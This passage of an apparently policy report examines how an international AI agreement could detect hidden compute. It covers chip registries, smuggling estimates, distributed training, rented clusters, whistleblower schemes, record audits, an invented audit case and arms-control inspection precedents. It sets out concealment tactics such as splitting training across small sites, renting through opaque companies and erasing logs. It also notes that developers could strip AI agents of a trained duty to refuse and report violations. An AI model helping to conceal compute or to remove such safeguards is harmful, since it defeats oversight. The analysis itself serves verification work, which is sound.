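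Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total sold grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026.

These public estimates are too rough to reveal a hidden cluster. Most of the confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the database leaves out smaller chip designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of compute to "Other" customers. The manufacturers' own records would be far more precise. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* attributes 71% of the world's AI compute to five American companies, so a registry could cover most of it by dealing with those five, though covering the remaining 29% would be much more work.

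### What smuggling shows about tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Despite this, Epoch AI estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's.

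Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100e, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. Then it used reports about dealers inside China to multiply their likely number by how much each one sold, and got about 700,000.

The two results roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. For the first method, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all chip smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

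Other estimates also have wide ranges. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. It estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

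Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In March 2026, American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two colleagues. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British research institute BISI, reports that prosecutors allege they diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers to China and used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China. If the allegation is true, counting machines is a poor check, and inspectors should also confirm each machine's identity and have it run a computation.

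The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Press investigators compared its imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips with the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia had catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. A registry is meant to reveal gaps like this one of about 50,000 chips, though the gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China.

Proven cases are much smaller. A plea deal involving the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. In another case, the FBI arrested three people in March 2026 over an order for 750 servers worth $170 million.

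Investigators can also compare countries' customs records, much as the IAEA matches exporters' and importers' reports. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they treat goods in transit, so a gap like this can help investigators decide where to look but is not proof of smuggling.

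### What a small untracked share could do

Even a registry with few gaps could miss enough compute for a large training run. The table is based on the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the power use of H100s, and the same 90 days at 40% utilisation.

| Share of world total | Compute | Power | Work in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10,000 H100e | 13 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 0.5% | 100,000 H100e | 130 MW | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
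| 1.5% | 300,000 H100e | 390 MW | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 3.3%, the central smuggling estimate | 660,000 H100e | 860 MW | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

These figures are upper limits, because the missing chips would not all belong to one owner. Some would be broken, misrecorded or scattered among small buyers. Smuggled chips in China belong to many companies, most of which presumably want them for ordinary business. But a government could gather some of these chips for a secret project.

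### The AI 2040 plan and its covert project

The most detailed public plan for tracking the world's chips is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the target is to track 98.5% of chips, using audited data centres called "whitesites". The technology to monitor these sites without mutual trust would take one to two years to develop. The plan also assumes that it will be about ten years before anyone can build up enough untrackable compute to matter.

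The scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029. If the target applies to compute, the untracked 1.5% would be 3 million H100e, nearly as much as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined used at the end of 2025. In one branch of the scenario, a covert national project has about 500,000 H100e, only 0.25% of the total.

According to the plan, such a project could exist but would fall behind, because compute drives much of AI's progress and open research would use about half of the 200 million H100e, some 200 times the covert project's compute. The harm from hidden chips therefore depends on how much AI work the rules allow. If governments shut down nearly all AI development, a secret cluster of even 100,000 chips could give its owner a real advantage.

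This argument is weaker if new methods matter more than compute. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one critic expects researchers to find and publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Chip tracking would then offer little protection. Another participant replies that around 90% of algorithmic progress has depended on large amounts of compute. The plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it requires companies to be very open about their research, and a covert project could read what they publish. A long pause would also help the covert project, which could keep working while the others waited.

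Ordinary computers are another possible source of untracked compute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, says one can barely imagine China enlisting 5–10% of the world's computers, and that it could not do so secretly. But if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, the plan suggests capping sales or redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI.

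Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that governments would accept the plan. China may not believe it is falling behind, and the two countries would have no agreed way to settle disputes about what the monitoring revealed. The critic also objects that the monitored data centres would let governments read most of what people ask AI to do. One of the plan's authors replies that the plan would still work if much more use were private, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. The privacy objection is strong against monitoring what chips do, but much weaker against recording where they are, which does not require reading anyone's messages.

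### Training spread over many small sites

Satellites are least useful if a developer splits a training run across many sites. The 10,000 chips could sit in 20 buildings with 500 chips each, and each building would draw about 0.65 MW. None would need a large substation or rows of cooling towers.

Distance used to make it impractical to split training between sites. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different examples, and all the groups combine their results after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, each exchange means sending about 200 GB, which takes 27 minutes on a connection of 1 gigabit per second. If the calculation for each step takes ten seconds, the chips are idle more than 99% of the time.

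Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way round this in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes and continue from the result. In an experiment with eight groups of chips, this method worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication. In the example above, 500 steps take 83 minutes, so the 27-minute exchange is no longer an obstacle, especially if the chips keep calculating while the data travel. Each site's traffic would average about 0.3 gigabits per second, an amount many ordinary businesses use.

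Developers have since done this over the public internet. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens in 2024, with computers on three continents. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight and token, this took 6 × 10²² FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens by volunteers who could join and leave as they liked. That comes to

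$$6\times(7.2\times10^{10})\times(1.1\times10^{12})\approx4.8\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The paper called it the largest run of its kind. It was eight times the size of INTELLECT-1, but about a twentieth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of Grok 4's training run. These results show that the method works across long distances and with unreliable participants, but not that it works as well at the frontier. A government would have some advantages over volunteers, since it could use identical machines and its own fast cables.

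Small sites matter to inspectors too. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could together do a large training run, and that a treaty may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Distributed training does not weaken a chip registry in the same way, because 10,000 missing chips leave the same gap in the records whether they are in one building or 20. More sites also mean more deliveries and more staff who might tip someone off.

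### Chips rented abroad

A developer that rents chips does not have to hide any. At $2 per chip-hour, for example, renting 10,000 H100s for 90 days would cost about $43 million, less than a tenth of the cost of building a 13 MW data centre. The chips could be in a well-known data centre in Malaysia, appear correctly in the registry and pass every location check while a customer in another country used them to train an undeclared model.

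Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. Its smuggling estimate excludes rented compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that US rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, subject to sanctions and some limits on use.

A government could require a licence to export AI chips to data centres that rent computing power to particular foreign customers. This rule would not require anyone to declare a training run, but data centre owners could hardly comply without identifying their customers, and those records could help an auditor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without a "Know Your Customer" scheme or something similar, the US government cannot know how China uses compute.

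Such checks can fail if a customer rents through a company that does not reveal its real owner, or divides its work among several clouds. A customer renting 3,500 chips from each of three providers would have more than 10,000, but each provider would see only a third of them. A regulator would probably have to combine the providers' records to notice the total, because cloud companies would be reluctant to share customer lists with each other.

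### What one state can do alone

A government can do much of this searching without anyone's permission, but it needs the other side's agreement to check most of the results.

| Task | What a state can do alone | What needs another state's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Find data centres | Study satellite images; demand electricity and building records at home | Enter a foreign building or see foreign electricity records |
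| Count chips | Make its own companies report what they make and sell; compare customs data | Count chips in foreign data centres and watch foreign factories |
| Check locations | Require location checks on chips that its companies export | Put the same checks on chips that the other state makes |
| Identify users | Make cloud companies at home check customers; attach conditions to exports | Verify customer records held by foreign companies |

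The United States can do more than most countries because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau keep track of their sales, and that the government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures.

American sales records don't cover chips that China makes for itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, but that could still be a large amount of compute. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of some 30 million H100 equivalents sold during the year, 4% of its share would be 800,000 H100 equivalents. To account for those chips, the United States would need China's factory records and access to verify those records.

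China would need even more from the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, against about 10% to China, and China has no control over the companies that sold most of it. China can photograph American data centres from space, but it can't force Nvidia to hand over its sales records, and it can't send inspectors to count the chips. The United States would therefore learn far more than China under a treaty that relied only on what each country could check alone.

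## What insiders, business records and intelligence can reveal

Satellites and electricity records reveal little about a small secret project, but people still have to build, fund and run it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that outsiders can find most data centres of 10,000 H100 equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that the search gets much harder below that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

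Research may need even less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed less than eight H100 equivalents for about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the best means of detecting covert projects.

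Insiders also help when the auditor knows about a cluster but not everything it is used for, because the engineer who started a job usually knows its purpose.

### Who would know

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three leading models: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out many others who might notice a violation, such as builders and suppliers.

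| What someone hides | Who would know |
|---|---|
| That a declaration about known work is false | Researchers and engineers who did the work; managers or officials who ordered the deception |
| Undeclared work on a known cluster | The same kinds of people, plus the staff who run the cluster |
| An undeclared data centre | All of these, plus builders, guards, suppliers of chips and power, and finance, purchasing and legal staff |

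Hiding a data centre better can require involving more people. A state could put a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that have built such facilities. Small sites, however, are harder to detect with instruments, and because they need fewer staff, they are also harder to find through people.

### The chance that somebody reports it

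If $n$ people know about a project and each has an independent chance $p$ of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, the result depends heavily on the number of people:

| People who know | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 500 | 99% |
| 200 | 87% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 10 | 10% |

The 1% is only an assumption. At 0.1%, even 200 people give a chance of just 18%.

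Colleagues also do not decide independently whether to report, because they share an employer, a culture and often the same fears. Suppose that half of all secret projects choose and watch their staff so carefully that nobody would ever report them, which is what a government is trying to do when it picks its most loyal engineers. In the other half, each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a report from a project with 200 people falls from 87% to 49%, and adding staff could never raise it above 50%.

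A developer can keep most of its staff from knowing that a project is undeclared. If only 20 of the 200 people on a project know, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 18%. Auditors can counter this by showing employees the part of the declaration that covers their own work. An engineer who thought a training run was routine may then notice that it is missing from the declaration.

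Automation could further reduce the number of insiders, since a project that uses AI agents needs fewer engineers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train such agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour, but the people who did so could become whistleblowers.

### How a whistleblower programme could work

Under a treaty, an employee may have trouble getting a message out. Encryption doesn't help someone who works in front of a camera on a computer that the government controls. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the developer regularly send relevant employees to an office that the auditor has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that whistleblowers would not stand out by staying longer. To check that the right people have come, the auditor could look at their publications and test whether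 they have the knowledge their jobs require.

At the office, each employee would read the relevant parts of the declaration on a supervised computer. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but could not see the screen. The employee could then tell the auditor what was false or missing.

Both sides would agree in advance on what employees may report. Employees could describe a suspected violation and give details that help the auditor investigate it, but could not hand over code, data or model weights. The agreement would also limit the auditor's questions, and employees could tell their employer if the auditor pressed them for trade secrets.

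A national regulator could use simpler methods. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends that the office let people report anonymously through a lawyer or a website, and that it advise employees who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

Most tips will lead nowhere. The SEC, the American financial regulator, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, mostly for tips from earlier years, since awards usually take years. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm if they rarely succeed. If they often succeeded, companies might expect punishment whether or not they obeyed the rules, and so would have less reason to obey them.

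To test a tip, an auditor needs details that other evidence can contradict. Suppose an employee says that 2,000 chips trained an undeclared model in March. The auditor can ask the employee for the code name, the dates and the user account, then compare them with the technical logs and electricity use. Requesting records for several months and clusters would be safer, because a request for that one job would reveal to the company that somebody had talked.

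### What makes people speak or stay silent

Beri and Baker studied 30 publicly known whistleblowers in 15 industries. At least 87% seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of them. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in at least 43% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act on the report was a deterrent in at least 40%.

The sample contains only successful cases, mostly famous ones, and no comparable group of people who kept quiet. It therefore can't provide an estimate of the missing $p$ in the formula, but it suggests that protection and a competent office would raise $p$.

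Paying whistleblowers could help too. The SEC gives them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI. They would keep the reward below the fine, since otherwise an employee and a company could break the law together and split the profit. Baker and colleagues would pay only for independently confirmed allegations.

A share of a small fine, however, would not be enough to offset what an insider can lose. Thirty percent of the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 would be only $300,000. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

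### What the law protects in December 2026

SB 53 builds on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a breach of any law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that an employee can therefore report a false safety statement, a missing risk report or an unreported incident. Employees responsible for handling safety incidents can also report a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send those who use it monthly updates on the company's response.

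The European Commission has an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes that people who report such breaches have had legal protection against retaliation only since 2 August 2026.

Because both laws depend mainly on breaches, they inherit the gaps in what developers have to declare.

| What the employee reports | California | EU |
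|---|---|---|
| A large model on the market without the required report or notification | Protected | Protected |
| An internal model that the company had no duty to report | Protected only if the employee handles safety incidents and reasonably believes there is a catastrophic risk | Probably not protected |
| A data centre that the company has not disclosed | Not protected for that alone | Probably not protected for that alone |

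California's law also doesn't protect contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the late changes to the bill. Outside evaluators have no protection either, according to LawAI. It also notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can sue for damages as well. The law protects reports to government bodies and to certain people inside the company. A private auditor such as METR is neither, so an employee who told METR's staff about a hidden model might not be protected.

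No comparable federal law exists. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, would let employees report violations or security flaws to Congress, the Justice Department or their managers, and would reinstate those who suffered retaliation with double back pay. It went to a committee in May 2025 and, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, had not moved by June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act in August.

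No employee is publicly known to have used the California or EU rules to expose an undeclared model or cluster, but some may have done so, since such reports can remain confidential. The known disputes show how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

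Legal protection for whistleblowers is least certain in government-led AI projects, where a treaty would need it most. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds it unclear how far American law would protect whistleblowers inside such a project. Someone who reports their own government to a foreign inspector might also face prosecution for espionage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests guaranteeing asylum to such people, and Scher would extend the guarantee to their families.

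### Interviews

Auditors could interview employees instead of waiting for one to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and Scher proposes the same for AI researchers. Interviews can also protect whistleblowers, because nobody outside the room knows which employee revealed something.

If a company declares that a third of its cluster was idle in May, but several researchers separately recall waiting days for chips that month, the company needs to explain the discrepancy. People who have agreed on a story find it harder to stay consistent when an auditor asks about such ordinary details. But a small, well-rehearsed group may manage it, and honest people also misremember.

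Scher suggests that researchers try to improve lie detection. Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing more reliable lie detectors, because governments could abuse them. Unreliable ones could flag far more innocent people than liars. If inspectors tested 10,000 researchers, 20 of whom worked on a secret project, a test that caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people would flag 16 liars and 998 innocent researchers.

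A simpler measure is to have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no prohibited work is taking place. Scher concedes that this would not stop a highly competent cheater. It might still help in a company, because signatories who faced penalties for a false statement would have a reason to check with colleagues before signing.

### Records that have to agree

Falsifying one document is much easier than keeping purchase records, electricity bills, payrolls, cloud contracts and accounts consistent with each other. Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s, which draw about 13 MW. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity would cost about $9.1 million. If the company spent $12.8 million, the extra money could have paid to power about 4,000 more chips.

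The difference in electricity spending might be due to other equipment or a price rise, so the auditor would look for the chips elsewhere in the accounts. At $30,000 each, 4,000 chips would have cost $120 million. The company would have to disguise both the purchase and the electricity, even though the supplier, the bank and the electricity company would have their own records. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking whether the declared spending makes sense. For example, an auditor should question a large AI company that claims to have used $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

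Hiring can reveal a project too. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI research, few enough for an intelligence service to notice if many of them changed jobs or stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

Records can also help estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten note that analysts have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit for a single hidden cluster, but it is still 100 times the 10,000 chips in the earlier examples.

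These checks work better on companies than on states, because a government can order a bank or an electricity company to falsify its records.

### National intelligence

Intelligence services can look for undeclared work without the other side's permission. They can recruit people, intercept messages, break into computers and follow payments for rented chips. Intercepted traffic may reveal less than expected because, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the most distinctive data flows in training stay on the cluster's internal network, which a project can cut off from the internet.

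A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have its inspection body rely mainly on member states for intelligence, on the grounds that governments would already have strong security reasons to watch each other. Baker and colleagues add that states would take a new risk by authorising an international agency to spy on them. Countries with weak intelligence services could instead rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

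Relying on rival governments' intelligence about each other would work only if they reported their findings honestly. A government might exaggerate a finding to damage its opponent, or keep a real one quiet during trade talks. It will also often refuse to explain how it obtained the information, since this could expose a spy or an intercepted line. The inspection body would then have to judge a claim without seeing the evidence for it. Two intelligence services may also appear to confirm each other when both relied on the same informant.

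IAEA inspectors could check the tips about Iran and Syria by taking their own samples. A tip about undeclared AI development is harder to check because a deleted model leaves no physical residue to sample. To be useful, the tip should point to something an inspector can check independently, such as a building, a purchase or a named employee.

### The risk of abuse

A government could use the same tools against its critics. Scher warns of political repression, the suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance, and considers whistleblower programmes among the least intrusive options. An employee who reports a hidden training run reveals one suspected violation, while software that records everything researchers type also collects their private messages, political views and complaints about their employer.

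Some of Scher's other options carry greater risks. In a sting operation, for example, agents would pretend to recruit for a secret project and see who accepted. This might deter people from joining a real one, but it could also entrap people who would otherwise have followed the rules, and make researchers suspicious of any new employer.

Informant schemes can also do harm, especially if the law bans broad areas of research and rewards people for denouncing colleagues. Limiting reports to specific violations and paying only for confirmed ones would reduce this danger. With those limits, a whistleblower office and voluntary interviews seem worth having even if they catch few cheats, because they cost little and encourage honest companies to look for mistakes. Constant monitoring of researchers is much harder to justify. It would burden thousands of people whose employers have declared them,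 while the staff of a secret project would be working on computers unknown to the inspectors.

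## Getting access when something does not add up

A meter reading, a missing log entry or an employee's tip can contradict a declaration without showing the cause. In a large data centre, the cause will usually be a faulty instrument, a sloppy record or a misunderstanding. An auditor therefore needs a sequence of steps that starts with a question and becomes more intrusive only if the answers are poor. Baker and colleagues suggest such a sequence for ambiguous findings, from asking for clarification to, in extreme cases, demanding that clusters be switched off.

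### An invented case

Suppose that Larch, an invented AI company, has a declared data centre with 50,000 H100s. For March it declares jobs on 40,000 of them and says the other 10,000 were switched off while contractors repaired the cooling pipes. Those 40,000 H100s and their servers draw at most about 52 MW, but the meter on the computer halls recorded an average of 58.5 MW. The extra 6.5 MW could have run 5,000 chips. At 40% utilisation, those chips could have done about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, half the EU's threshold.

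The auditor first asks for an explanation. Larch replies that storage equipment it moved into the halls in February draws 2.6 MW, and the delivery notes match its account. That leaves 3.9 MW unexplained, enough to power 3,000 chips.

The auditor then requests the repair records, which show that the contractors finished work on 3,000 chips on 3 March and switched them on. The job log, however, has no entry for those chips. Larch's declaration was wrong, but perhaps only because nobody had updated a spreadsheet.

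In interviews, two technicians separately say that a hardware team was stress-testing the repaired chips. Such a test looks for faults by running every chip at full load, and it bypasses the software that logs jobs, so it would explain both the electricity use and the missing entries. But one of them mentions that the test takes a week, and the chips ran for four weeks.

Next, the auditor samples more of the work. The hardware team repeats the test on a few chips, and the auditor compares their electricity use with detailed records for the repaired racks. The records match the test for the first seven days, but the other 21 days look like training, which on 3,000 chips comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is far below the legal thresholds, so Larch may not have broken the law, but it gave the auditor a false declaration.

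The auditor visits the data centre, counts the chips and finds that someone has erased the racks' storage. A fibre-optic cable runs from the racks to a building that is not on Larch's list of sites. When the auditor asks to see that building, Larch says it belongs to a customer and refuses.

The auditor can now report only that it cannot verify Larch's declaration. The report should give the facts (3,000 chips, 21 days, one building the auditor was refused access to) and should not claim that Larch has a hidden model, because the building might contain only backup disks. The IAEA's Board used similar wording about North Korea in 1993.

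Baker and colleagues also consider a precautionary pause, in which the developer switches off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, closing Larch's data centre would cost about $2.4 million a day but would not stop work in the unlisted building. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings. Without such penalties, Larch could do five such runs, give a poor explanation for each, and exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in total without anyone proving a violation.

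### Who could order each step today

An evaluator can do only what its contract allows, while regulators and courts have more power over documents than over data centres.

| Step | Evaluator under contract | Regulator or court | Nearest precedent for a state | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Can ask anything | The European Commission can ask informally, then formally | Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can question each other | The question stays open; ignoring a formal EU demand risks a fine |
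| Request records | Those the contract covers | The Commission, about a particular model; California's attorney general by subpoena | The IAEA, for nuclear material | The evaluator can say so if the contract permits; a court can enforce a subpoena |
| Interview staff | Those the contract lets it meet | The attorney general or a court can compel testimony | Chemical weapons inspectors | As for records |
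| Sample more workloads | If the contract provides for it | The Commission can test a known model; a court could order tests as evidence in a lawsuit | The IAEA can have a plant's stock measured again | The auditor cannot confirm the declared work |
| Visit a known site | By invitation | A court, in a lawsuit or by search warrant | Routine inspections | The evaluator can withdraw; defying a court order is punishable |
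| Visit an unlisted site | By invitation, and only if the owner agrees | A court, if it has enough evidence about that site | IAEA special inspections; chemical challenge inspections | The auditor cannot rule out undeclared work there |
| Report that it cannot verify compliance | If the contract allows publication | A regulator can say so or sue | The IAEA's Board | The company's consent is unnecessary, unless the contract says otherwise |

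The EU's rules for general-purpose models do not expressly let the Commission enter a data centre. A search warrant normally requires evidence of a crime, and leaving a training run out of a report under California's SB 53 carries only civil penalties. A regulator with the evidence in the invented case would have trouble getting into the second building.

No treaty currently lets anyone order these steps against a state. A government can ask questions through diplomats, but the other state has no obligation to answer. The United States has some leverage over data centres that use its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* discusses checks on how foreign buyers use exported chips. The Commerce Department, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks, which would take about a year to introduce. The host government could still keep inspectors out, but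 it would risk losing future chip deliveries.

A treaty could make refusing an inspection a violation in itself. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) points out that nuclear safeguards work this way, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same principle for AI. Otherwise a state could accept a small penalty for blocking an inspection to avoid a larger one for what inspectors would find.

### The chemical inspection that nobody has requested

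The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest right of access of any global arms treaty. A member that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of any place in that country, declared or not. The convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), then sends a team.

According to Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a request to inspect a suspected state goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. The council has 41 members, so the state needs 31 votes to block an inspection. If inspections instead needed a majority in favour, a state with powerful friends could easily stop them.

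The treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site sets a timetable for access to a suspected site. The suspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. It may dispute the boundary of the site, but it must let them inside the area they asked for within 108 hours of their arrival. With the minimum notice, the state therefore has up to five days between learning the location and letting the inspectors in. During that time the state, and later the inspectors, record every vehicle that leaves the site. The inspectors may also inspect outgoing vehicles, but not people or their private cars.

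Recording vehicles would also help at an AI data centre, where someone might try to truck the chips away. But a developer could send a model out over the network, so an AI version would have to monitor network connections too. It would also have to require developers to preserve all logs from the moment of the request, and penalise them for any that disappeared.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states request challenge inspections to search undeclared places, but none did so in its first 25 years, and the procedure has never had a real test. By contrast, the American Chemical Society counts more than 5,500 routine inspections, which are cooperative visits to verify what states have declared, in over 80 countries between April 1997 and June 2014.

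The accuser has reasons to hold back. It has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which may expose its sources, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared. States have also settled doubts in less confrontational ways. Trapp describes informal clarifications, technical assistance and deadlines set by the council, which worked well until the use of chemical weapons in Syria divided the organisation's members.

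After an attack at Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. An inspection could have shown whether that site had anything to do with chemical weapons, but it would not have punished the attack, which was a large part of what the allies wanted.

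The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, but there is no way to tell. For AI, the safer lesson is that less confrontational visits should be so common that requesting one does not seem like an accusation. One way is to agree in advance on a number of visits per year, as the United States and the Soviet Union tried to do in 1963.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that neither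 came from seismology.

Science could not settle how many inspections were enough, because the answer depends on how many secret tests would matter and how much risk a government will take. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 70 unexplained tremors in a year are secret tests and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have about a 37% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 68% chance. If only one tremor is a secret test, the chances fall to 4% and 10%.

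Disagreement about evasion made this harder. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity, but nobody knew how easily it could dig one in secret. Opponents of a ban assumed it was easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. The talks failed, partly for this reason, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

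### Why proof of compliance can expose secrets

The Soviet government feared that inspectors would also spy. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. A state will limit its weapons only if it can check that its rival does too. But the access that reassures the rival may also show it what to attack, or how to catch up. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they cannot agree, even if both would prefer the limits.

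How bad the problem is depends on the technology. A missile silo is large, stays where it is and has one purpose, so inspectors can count silos by satellite without seeing much else. A fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to go inside the factory to find out which. Outsiders can see a data centre and its power supply, as they can see a silo, but like a fermenter it can have several uses. The same cluster may run a commercial chatbot, secret research and military work.

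Daley agrees that better technology helps by letting an auditor learn more from less intrusive data, but argues that it also makes the data riskier to provide. In the invented case, the detailed electricity record that exposed three weeks of training would also show when Larch's other runs started, how often they crashed and how much computing power it could assemble in an emergency. A state also has to consider what its rival might use future AI systems to infer from records it hands over today.

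Daley expects this to become a cycle. A state that fears exposure provides less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which put more secrets at risk. Daley argues that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

This could happen, but it isn't inevitable. Daley doesn't measure how much exposure better analysis adds, and satellites made some nuclear agreements easier because neither side had to admit inspectors. Much depends on who holds the raw data. If Larch sends its electricity records to a rival, every improvement in analysis exposes more. If software approved by both sides examines the records and reports only whether they match the declared jobs, better analysis mostly improves detection. Daley proposes a similar remedy called "filterability", which means designing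 a check so that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else, and so that the inspected side can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley says it is conjecture whether this is possible for AI against a determined state.

### Managed access

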